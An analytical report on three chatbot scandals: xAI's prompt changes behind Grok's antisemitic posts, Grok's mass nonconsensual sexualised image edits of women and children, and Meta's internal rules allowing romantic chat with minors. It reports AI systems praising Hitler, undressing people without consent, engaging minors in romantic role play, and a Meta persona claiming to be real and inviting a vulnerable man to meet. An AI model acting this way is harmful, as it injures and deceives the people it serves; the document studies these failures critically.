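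Calling the instructions "deprecated" explains only how they got back into the prompt. Someone at xAI had once written them and used them on purpose. One of the eleven was not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that xAI had added much the same warning to Grok's prompt two months earlier. The line about offending the politically correct also closely resembles the one the company had just added publicly. So the accident, if it was one, restored instructions with much the same aim as the current ones. Pixel Envy made a similar point when it changed an article's title from "Grok Goes Nazi" to *Grok is Made Nazi*, on the grounds that people had made Grok more likely to respond with hatred. People at xAI did write the instructions, but that doesn't mean anyone there wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

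The explanation also embarrassed xAI because it involved lines that had never appeared in the company's published prompts. Willison had first blamed the two public lines, and corrected himself after xAI blamed the unpublished ones. Gruber (2025) pointed out that publishing the prompts had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after the "white genocide" episode, and concluded that it did not publish all of them. The omission could be an innocent result of the same fault, since xAI could not publish instructions it did not know it was using. But the public record was still missing the relevant instructions when people most needed it to explain Grok's behaviour.

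xAI's account is therefore probably right about what changed on the night of 7 July. It is incomplete about why Grok was so ready to respond as it did, and it leaves out the instruction that the company had chosen most recently.

### What xAI put back

xAI launched the Grok 4 assistant on 9 July, the day after it switched off the bot on X, with the same permission to be politically incorrect in its prompt. A copy of that prompt, which Willison posted on GitHub (simonw, 2025) and which is dated just after midnight on 11 July, repeats word for word the sentence about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. If xAI had concluded that it should never have encouraged such answers, it would have removed the sentence from the assistant's prompt too.

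This might have been an oversight, because xAI had planned the launch before the scandal and may already have written the prompt. The next version of the assistant's prompt, copied in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), keeps the permission but adds that such claims need "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also extends the warning about biased media to posts by X users. This version is harder to explain as an oversight, because somebody at xAI must have read the sentence to add the condition, and decided to keep the rest.

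Reports disagree about whether xAI restored or removed Grok's permission to give politically incorrect answers around 15 July, when it announced another round of changes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* (2025), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, states that xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed such answers. The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, published on 15 July, reports that xAI had briefly removed the permission and then restored it "in recent days". But BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the company seemed to have removed it in the 15 July update.

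xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, with a separate file for each product and a record of every change. Willison (2025) found two changes around 15 July. One, in a file with "grok4" in its name, told the assistant to ignore web content about its identity. The other told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on Musk's stated beliefs.

BusinessGhana quotes this "independent analysis" line and presents a second line as new too, but the second, which begins "If the query requires analysis of current events", was already in the public prompt of 6 July, directly before the "politically incorrect" permission. The Grok 4 assistant's version began "If the user asks a controversial query". So BusinessGhana and the Times were almost certainly both describing the bot on X, and the return of the old line supports the Times's account that xAI had restored an earlier prompt.

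The apparent removal probably comes from GitHub showing deleted lines next to added ones. If xAI replaced one permission with another, a reader could notice the deleted wording and miss its replacement. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* supports this reading, because its reporter looked at the prompts after the change and still found an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

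| Date in July 2025 | Bot on X | Grok 4 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | xAI adds the permission | Not yet released |
| 8 | xAI removes it and switches off the bot | Not yet released |
| 10–11 | New instructions to distrust mainstream media | Permission present |
| 13 | Probably a permission in other words | Permission present, if claims have empirical evidence |
| 15 | Permission of 6 July probably restored | No clear sign of removal |

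The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) had already described this split on 11 July. By then, xAI had taken the permission away from Grok 3, the model behind the bot during the scandal, and given it to Grok 4. Someone who read about only one product would have thought either that xAI had abandoned the idea, if they read about the bot, or that it had learned nothing, if they read about the assistant.

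The update of 15 July also dealt with a different problem. Users had noticed that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or Israel, it often searched X for Musk's posts first, although the prompt contained no such instruction. xAI explained that the model identified itself as xAI's and tried to align itself with the company. In a note in the prompt, a developer wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself.

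Here xAI seems to have withdrawn the behaviour for good. In a February 2026 prompt archived by elifuzz (2026), the company still tells Grok not to search for or rely on Musk's beliefs when giving its own opinion on contentious topics. This counts in the company's favour, since Musk might have enjoyed having his views consulted, and it shows that xAI could make a correction last when it wanted to.

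By February 2026, at least one Grok prompt no longer contained the permission to be politically incorrect. That prompt instructs Grok not to defend slurs or tropes about any group, but also states that Grok has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". xAI had apparently decided to forbid attacks on people for belonging to a group while still allowing offensive content, a distinction its July prompts had not made.

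### The Times test of 41 questions

The Times tried to measure how much these wording changes had altered the politics of Grok's answers. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the connection that outside programmers use. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, which let them recreate older versions of Grok and compare their answers. The radio station WBUR (2025) says the newspaper examined thousands of answers.

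By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* adds that later changes moved Grok back toward neutral.

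The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This suggests that Grok's right-wing slant came from the instructions xAI had written, because a slant from the training data should have appeared in the business version too.

The overall count is weak evidence of a systematic shift to the right. "More than half" of 41 questions could be as few as 21 moving right, and a third is about 14 moving left. If each of those 35 changes had been equally likely to go either way, 21 or more would have gone to the right about 16 per cent of the time. The changes also followed a pattern by subject, which chance would not explain. But that pattern includes a leftward shift that xAI presumably did not want, so a prompt is evidently a crude way to control a chatbot's politics.

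Individual answers are better evidence of intent, because some of them changed in the direction Musk had asked for. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, after Musk had complained, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Another time, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Its answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

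The test also measures only the effect of the published prompts, so it could not include the old, unpublished instructions that xAI blamed for the posts of 8 July. Its survey questions don't recreate the threads Grok read on X, which could be full of abuse. The test therefore provides little evidence about why Grok praised Hitler. A shift to the right doesn't necessarily make answers less accurate, and on some economic questions either answer may be reasonable. On political violence, though, the new answer contradicted the evidence that had started the argument.

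### Rejecting the posts and keeping the aim

xAI clearly rejected the antisemitic posts. It deleted them, switched off the bot and apologised, and praise of Hitler was of no use to a company about to launch a flagship product and announce contracts with the American government. But it kept the aim of making Grok less deferential to the media and more willing to offend. Musk had announced that aim in advance, and the company wrote it into several prompts and restored the permission to offend within a week of removing it.

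The same distinction applies to OpenAI, which withdrew an extremely flattering model and restored one that flattered users more mildly. The evidence is clearer for xAI, because a written instruction in a prompt is more direct evidence of intent than a reward signal. xAI wanted Grok to give politically incorrect answers, but not Nazi ones. It remains uncertain whether the company knowingly accepted the risk of Nazi answers to get politically incorrect ones.

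Carelessness adequately explains the evidence from before 8 July. Grok's answer about the Holocaust in May had given xAI a warning, and NPR recalls that Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users led it to praise Hitler within a day. But xAI could have believed that asking for well-substantiated claims would keep Grok within limits. In that case, the company foresaw the danger but wrongly trusted its precautions.

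After 8 July that excuse was weaker, since xAI knew what its chatbot could do. The company deleted the old instructions, tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and added checks before release. For the Grok 4 assistant it also demanded empirical evidence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025) calls the company's excuse flimsy and traces the whole affair to Musk's wish to put his politics into the model. This is fair about the aim, but restoring the newer permission without the old instructions was defensible if those instructions really were the main cause. Outsiders would need xAI's test results to judge that.

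### Three explanations in less than five months

Each of xAI's explanations is plausible by itself, since employees do make unauthorised changes and old code does get reactivated. The explanations are less convincing together, because all three incidents favoured Musk's opinions or interests. The February instruction protected his reputation, the May one promoted a theory he had often repeated, and the July ones resembled a change he had publicly promised. If accidental instructions were equally likely to suit him or annoy him, all three would suit him only one time in eight.

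A one-in-eight chance isn't very unlikely, and people are also more likely to notice and report incidents that fit a story about Musk. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that he ordered any of the changes. An employee who knows what the owner wants may try to provide it without asking. Babuschkin said the employee in February thought the change "would help", so the employee evidently believed that xAI would welcome a chatbot that ignored criticism of its owner. Babuschkin also said that someone more familiar with the company's culture would have known better. In May, somebody again changed the prompt in line with Musk's opinions.

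Poor control over the prompt would account for all three of xAI's explanations, so they are not independent evidence of bad faith. One person could change the prompt in February, someone still could in May, and in July the company did not know which instructions its own bot was following. But the same weakness makes each new denial less useful. A company's first claim that a change was unauthorised describes an exception to its normal practice. By July, hasty and poorly checked prompt changes were normal at xAI, and its leaders had known about the problem since February.

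## Grok's sexualised image edits, December 2025 to January 2026

In July 2025 xAI switched off Grok's account on X about 16 hours after the update that led it to praise Hitler. Six months later the same account was answering strangers' requests to undress women in photographs, but xAI left it on. An employee publicly acknowledged the problem on 1 January 2026. The company took a week from then to limit the feature to paying subscribers, and almost another week to stop the account from putting real people in bikinis. The separate Grok app and website continued to make such pictures after that.

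### How the edits spread

On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures and videos on the site. A user only had to tag @grok beneath somebody's photograph and type an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. The original poster did not have to agree to the edit or know about it.

Some people were already using Grok for sexual images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, cites an analysis that dates the first successes to 20–22 December, when users got Grok to make scantily clad images and then told it to make the clothes transparent. According to Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, the detection company Copyleaks thought the trend may have begun with adult performers who wanted sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising.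 Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not agreed. The trend took off between 28 and 31 December, and the next two weeks went as follows:

- On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.
- On 1 January, a user complained that it was "wildly irresponsible" to offer such a feature without stopping it from working on children. An xAI employee thanked the user and replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails.
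- On 2 January, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, and French prosecutors promised to investigate. Musk reacted to the subject with a laughing emoji.
- On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X's safety account added that it removed such content and suspended accounts.
- On 5 January, the British regulator contacted both companies urgently, and a European Commission spokesperson called the images illegal.
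- On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the site's history, without mentioning the images.
- On 8 January, X limited the @Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers.
- On 10 and 11 January, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
- On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes an early post in which Grok wrote "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The post is poor evidence of what the company knew, because Grok will write an apology for anyone who asks. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) makes this point about another of Grok's apologies, and notes that neither Musk nor the companies had officially acknowledged the problem by 2 January. The employee's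 reply is better evidence, because it shows that someone on the staff knew by 1 January that the feature might be working on images of children. Musk knew by 3 January that people were using Grok to make illegal content.

### How many images

The main published counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, because outsiders cannot see what people make privately in the app. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a company that collects posts and found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, a fourteenfold rise. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, and checked some results by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of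 the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, also counted men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which implies about 3 million overall. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, which implies about 23,000. The estimate for children is rough, because sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 and age is hard to judge from a picture.

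Neither total separates images made with consent from those made without it. The CCDH counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk's own picture and the performers' advertising. Even if the women in half of the newspaper's estimated 1.8 million images had consented, Grok would still have posted about 100,000 sexualised images a day of women who had not.

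In a 14 January statement that ForkLog reproduces, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The CCDH's definition would count an image of a child in a bikini as sexualised even though the child is not naked, so Musk's denial could be true and still leave most of the complaint unanswered.

### What each restriction left open

The subscription rule greatly reduced the number of images on X. The company said the rule would also help hold abusers accountable, and a paying customer is usually easier to trace than an anonymous one. But subscribers could still undress people in images, and everyone else could do so for free elsewhere. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* quotes a British government spokesperson's complaint that X had turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service".

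The rules that X announced on 14 January depended on how people reached Grok and where they lived.

| Way of using Grok | From 8 January | From 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies by the @Grok account | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with no edits of real people in revealing clothing anywhere in the world |
| The Grok tab inside X | Free | Free, but X says it blocks such images where they are illegal |
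| The Grok app and website | Free | Free, with a promise of the same block where such images are illegal |

According to Conger and colleagues, the public account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Other ways of using Grok hardly changed at first. On 15 January, a Gizmodo reporter got the website to show Musk in a bikini, and it would also take the bikini off.

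Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States ran a more systematic test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other, asked for sexual or humiliating versions, and said the people in them had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent). In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67 per cent). xAI may have improved its filters in between, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

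The British regulator later said that xAI had also restricted the standalone service in January, to stop people generating or viewing pictures of real people in revealing clothes. If this restriction was in force by the 27th, it either often failed or did not apply everywhere the reporters were working.

Later tests found further gaps. A reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress pictures of himself, and the website didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In November, Virginia state investigators found that Grok still sexualised ordinary photographs without asking about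 consent. When it blocked a request, it showed them which words had triggered the filter, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

### What the companies had heard before

X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. A person who worked on Grok's image generator said that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. That June, a post on X about such requests received more than 27 million views.

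During the same months, xAI was loosening its rules. It had originally told staff who reviewed Grok's output to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to make it. By the summer it had changed this policy, and in August it launched "spicy mode", a setting for sexual content. Its safety team had two or three people for most of the year. One of Gold's sources said that at a meeting shortly before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Three senior safety and model-behaviour staff announced their departures around that time.

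Most of these details come from anonymous current or former staff, and xAI did not answer either news organisation's questions. One published document is consistent with the staff accounts. Virginia's lawsuit quotes a system prompt that told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to conclude too much from words such as "teenage" or "girl", according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The prompt does not tell Grok to undress anyone, and an operator might write it to stop a chatbot from refusing innocent requests. But it does mean that somebody at xAI had considered ambiguous requests about young people and chosen leniency.

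X's formal risk assessments, which European law requires every year, give a very different impression. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The people who wrote the reports may have trusted X's controls or never heard the warnings. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety staff struggled even to find out which team at xAI to contact. However, another of Gold's sources said that employees had raised concerns with Musk himself about Grok's inappropriate content.

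### Misuse or toleration

xAI's defence is that people abused a lawful tool. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The company told Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, that users had deliberately worked around its safeguards, and that it had moved quickly to strengthen them. It said it now screens every prompt and every finished image.

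These requests are hard to filter in some respects. Changing somebody's clothes in a picture is often lawful, and a photograph does not show whether its subject has consented. X usually found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which does not work for a picture that Grok has just made. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that a company can build guardrails that detect children in an image, but these slow the service down, require more computing and reject some harmless requests. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* mentions earlier reports that ChatGPT and Gemini could also make people's clothing more revealing.

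But most of these users did not need to work around any safeguards. The non-profit AI Forensics examined 50,000 requests to Grok from the last week of December and found that "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the common words. The Reuters reporters told Grok they had no consent and usually got their pictures anyway. Even a filter that caught only such blatant requests would have been very useful, and competitors evidently had one.

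The geographical limits are harder to reconcile with xAI's defence. A company that blocks an edit only in countries where it is illegal has some means of blocking it and has chosen not to use it elsewhere. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement. xAI may believe that it should permit whatever the law permits, and Musk said as much, but then the images people can still make result from its policy and not from clever abuse.

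The sale of access is more ambiguous. Virginia alleges that X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose by 18 per cent in a single day after it introduced the subscription rule. One day's revenue is not enough to establish a motive, and the rule did reduce the number of these images. But if X mainly wanted to trace abusers, it is odd that anonymous users could still make the same pictures for free on the website.

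Blaming users is weak evidence of what a company intended, since a company that did not want these images would also want to punish the people who asked for them. In July 2026, xAI sued a 67-year-old man whom it accused of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). The lawsuit is compatible with a sincere wish to stop abuse, but it would be more convincing evidence of one if Grok had reliably refused such requests by then.

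xAI wanted Grok to make sexual pictures, since it built a mode for them. There is no good evidence that it wanted strangers to undress women in images without their consent, but it knew by the first days of January that they were doing so on a huge scale, and it tolerated this by leaving the feature on. If the accounts of earlier warnings are accurate, xAI began tolerating this months before.

The case is different for sexualised images of children, because xAI's policy banned them and X suspended some of the accounts responsible. Between September and December 2025, xAI also sent the US clearing house more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation, although Virginia alleges that over 90 per cent were at first unusable because xAI had left out basic user data. But the companies ran the feature for at least a week knowing that it was producing some of these images, so they accepted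 the risk of more even though they did not want them.

### What switching it off would have cost

xAI did not have to perfect a filter before it acted. It could have disabled image editing in the public account's replies while it built one, and let the account go on answering in words.

The newspaper's figures allow an estimate of how many lawful pictures a shutdown would have blocked. Grok posted about 490,000 images a day during the surge, and about 200,000 of those were sexualised images of women. A shutdown would therefore have blocked at most 290,000 other pictures a day, and fewer if the sexualised images of men and children are excluded. Users could still have made harmless edits in the app, and few people can have depended on the editing feature, which was only nine days old on 2 January. If X had switched it off at the end of that day, it would have prevented about 1.2 million sexualised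 images of women by the end of 8 January, assuming that Grok produced them at a steady rate.

A filter against revealing clothing, like the one X announced on 14 January, blocks far fewer legitimate uses than switching the feature off. Those it does block are mostly jokes like Musk's and performers' pictures of themselves. But a filter takes time to build and test, and it lets some revealing images through, as the leotards showed. X could have used both remedies by switching the feature off first and restoring it with the filter.

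The commercial cost of a quick shutdown would have been larger. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 per cent higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, and that the app rose into the top ten free apps on Apple's store. Musk boasted about the rankings during the scandal. Some new users may have come for other reasons, but a quick shutdown would have given up attention that xAI had been seeking for months. The delay was expensive too. By June, according to Clubic, SpaceX had put its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million.

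### The inquiries as of December 2026

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It welcomed the restrictions of 14 January but continued the investigation. In October, it said it had gathered extensive evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' reports, and would now decide whether X had met its duties. It had not yet issued a provisional decision, which must come before a final one. Ofcom cannot investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots, but it persuaded the company to stop people in Britain from making or viewing pornography there.

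The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. When Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the investigation was still open and the Commission had not fined X over Grok. It had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that was before the flood of images. An EU ban on AI tools that make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent took effect in the week of Vergnolle's article. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were not missing by accident", a researcher's judgement that rests partly on press reports and on allegations in lawsuits.

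The French inquiry is criminal and also covers other complaints about X. Police searched the company's Paris office on 3 February, and Musk ignored a summons for 20 April. In May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they could prove that, it would show that Musk wanted the edits to continue rather than merely tolerated them.

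In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. People whose images Grok sexualised have also filed a proposed class action in California, and in September a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas. In November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. They accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety, and Virginia's attorney general calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, so the court may have to decide what the companies knew.

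None of these authorities had published a finding on that question by early December. The nearest thing to an admission is in SpaceX's stock market filing of May 2026, which MLex (2026) quotes. SpaceX warned investors that spicy mode carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Companies list almost every possible risk in such filings, and this one came four months after the scandal, so it does not show what xAI expected in December. But SpaceX was still offering the mode when it gave this warning.

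## Meta's written rules on romantic chat with children, August 2025

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages were erroneous and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. The removal therefore took two weeks at most. Because Meta had written its decision down, there is much better evidence than in OpenAI's case that the company had accepted the behaviour beforehand. The evidence is also more direct than in the Grok cases, where outsiders had to infer xAI's position from its prompts, its delays and the accounts of former staff.

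### The rules and who approved them

Meta's staff and contractors used "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes a rule that let chatbots engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta also allowed them to praise a child's looks, and gave sample lines of romantic role play with a minor, but chatbots could not describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the document had a section on chats with users who describe themselves as children.

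Meta's drafters named children in the rules, wrote examples and stated where the permission ended, so somebody had thought about which answers to allow. If they had permitted romance in general and forgotten to exclude minors, the text would not have mentioned children.

Still, Meta permitted these conversations but did not ask for them. It wrote in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". An advocate quoted by Common Dreams called the rules part of "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors", but a permission alone cannot prove that intent. It does show, about as clearly as anything could, that Meta knowingly accepted the behaviour. Published behaviour specifications reveal less about what an operator will tolerate, because they mostly describe how it would like its model to behave.

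According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. These approvals help to show that Meta, and not just a drafter, accepted romantic chat with children. xAI could blame its February prompt on an employee who had asked nobody, but Meta could not do the same. Senator Ed Markey called it "inexplicable" that the passage had got into the standards if it was an error.

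The lawyers or the ethicist may have approved the 200 pages without reading this section. The drafts could settle whether the passage was an error. If they showed that a reviewer had objected to it in the margin and a manager had kept it, that would rule out a drafting error. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in August 2025. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft, marked-up copy and final version, and asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force.

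### Why the quick removal counts for little

Meta could delete a few paragraphs in minutes, and it had a strong reason to do so whatever it had intended, because no large company would want to tell a reporter that it stood by such a rule.

The removal adds little evidence that the permission was a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts out 80 per cent sure that it was a mistake. Suppose also that, after a reporter's call, a company that had made a mistake would have a 95 per cent chance of deleting the passage within two weeks, and a company that had meant it would have a 90 per cent chance. The deletion should then make the observer only about 81 per cent sure.

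The permission and the approvals are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence. Suppose the chance of finding a rule this explicit, with examples, a stated limit and the approval of three departments, is 0.05 if it was a mistake and 0.5 if Meta had decided to allow such chats. This divides the observer's odds that it was a mistake by ten, to about 0.42 to 1, or a probability of 30 per cent.

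Removing the rule also did not change the chatbots Meta had already trained. Meta did not announce until 29 August that it was training its systems to avoid flirting with minors (Singh, 2025, *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report raises teen safety*).

The removal looks even slower when measured from the first public warning Meta received. In April 2025 a Wall Street Journal investigation, archived by the AI Incident Database, found through hundreds of test conversations that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users of all ages. Fortune (2025) reported that staff in several departments had raised concerns, and that Meta changed the chatbots' behaviour after the Journal's article appeared. State attorneys general followed with a letter on 27 May, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published.

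Even so, the permission stayed in the standards until August, more than three months after the Journal's article. If Meta had believed in April that its chatbots were breaking its rules, the obvious next step would have been to check the rules given to the people training them. A large company might neglect to do that, but the neglect would weaken its claim to have acted as soon as it knew.

### What could still support Meta's account

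The rules show signs of careless drafting. Meta offers its chatbots to people aged 13 and over, yet one of the approved compliments was for an eight-year-old. This suggests the drafters were working through hypothetical cases without thinking much about who used the product. But children do get onto Meta's services by giving false birth dates, so the drafters may have had real users in mind.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, also told Reuters that the company had clear policies against content that sexualises children and against sexualised role play between adults and minors. A copy of these policies dated before August 2025 would help Meta considerably, because the executives might have known only the stricter rule. But the two rules could also have coexisted without anyone noticing a conflict, since a drafter could have read the ban on sexualised role play between adults and minors as not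 covering romance between a minor and a chatbot.

Meta might also have trained its chatbots to be stricter than the standards required, in which case the permission would have had little effect on children. The Journal's tests are strong evidence against this, because the chatbots did much of what the standards allowed and sometimes went further.

Stone's best point is that Meta enforced its rules inconsistently. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, later testified for New Mexico in a lawsuit against Meta. He cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67 per cent of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Testers were trying to provoke failures, and Meta said it never released the product they tested, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. The tests do show that a chatbot's bad answer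 can be a poor guide to its operator's rules. But weak enforcement cannot explain why Meta had written that the behaviour was acceptable.

### What Meta's staff wrote in 2024

The New Mexico case also revealed some of Meta's internal messages. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a court filing that became public on 26 January 2026. The messages date from around the time Meta released its AI companions in early 2024.

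In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should try to block them. An employee reported in February that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also wanted to block them and to prevent sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". In March two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be able to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

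Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions. In an email, he asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for this and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". OpenAI's testers had also given a warning before the GPT-4o launch, but people still dispute how precisely they described the problem, whereas Clegg specified both the behaviour and the users in writing.

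These messages make a drafting error much less likely. They show that senior people had discussed romance and minors, and had decided to forbid the most explicit material but allow much that was less explicit. The standards set a similar limit. Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking", and pointed out that even the documents it chose show Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users. That is a fair defence against the charge that Meta wanted sexual chats with children, but it hardly supports the claim that Meta allowed romantic chats by mistake.

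The evidence about Zuckerberg himself is weaker, because he wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) cites two people familiar with the meetings who said Zuckerberg complained in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (Hasnain) quotes the Journal's similar conclusion that the chatbots' behaviour was "not an accident" and followed decisions to make them as engaging as possible. Jeff Horwitz reported the Journal's story before moving to Reuters, so these accounts may share some anonymous sources. New Mexico obtained the emails through the court, so they do not depend on those sources.

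Meta therefore seems to have knowingly accepted romantic chat with teenagers as part of making its companions more engaging. The passage about an eight-year-old may well have been a mistake in applying a policy that Meta had chosen.

### What Meta changed afterwards

Meta's first changes removed the passages on flirting and romance with children, but Stone said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to provide the revised standards. Horwitz reports that Meta still allowed romantic role play with adults, and that the standards did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

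The second gap had already contributed to a death. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and was often confused, set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot had told him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. Horwitz found that the persona was still inviting users on dates four months after Wongbandue's death. Meta evidently considered romantic chat a feature and was changing only which users could have it.

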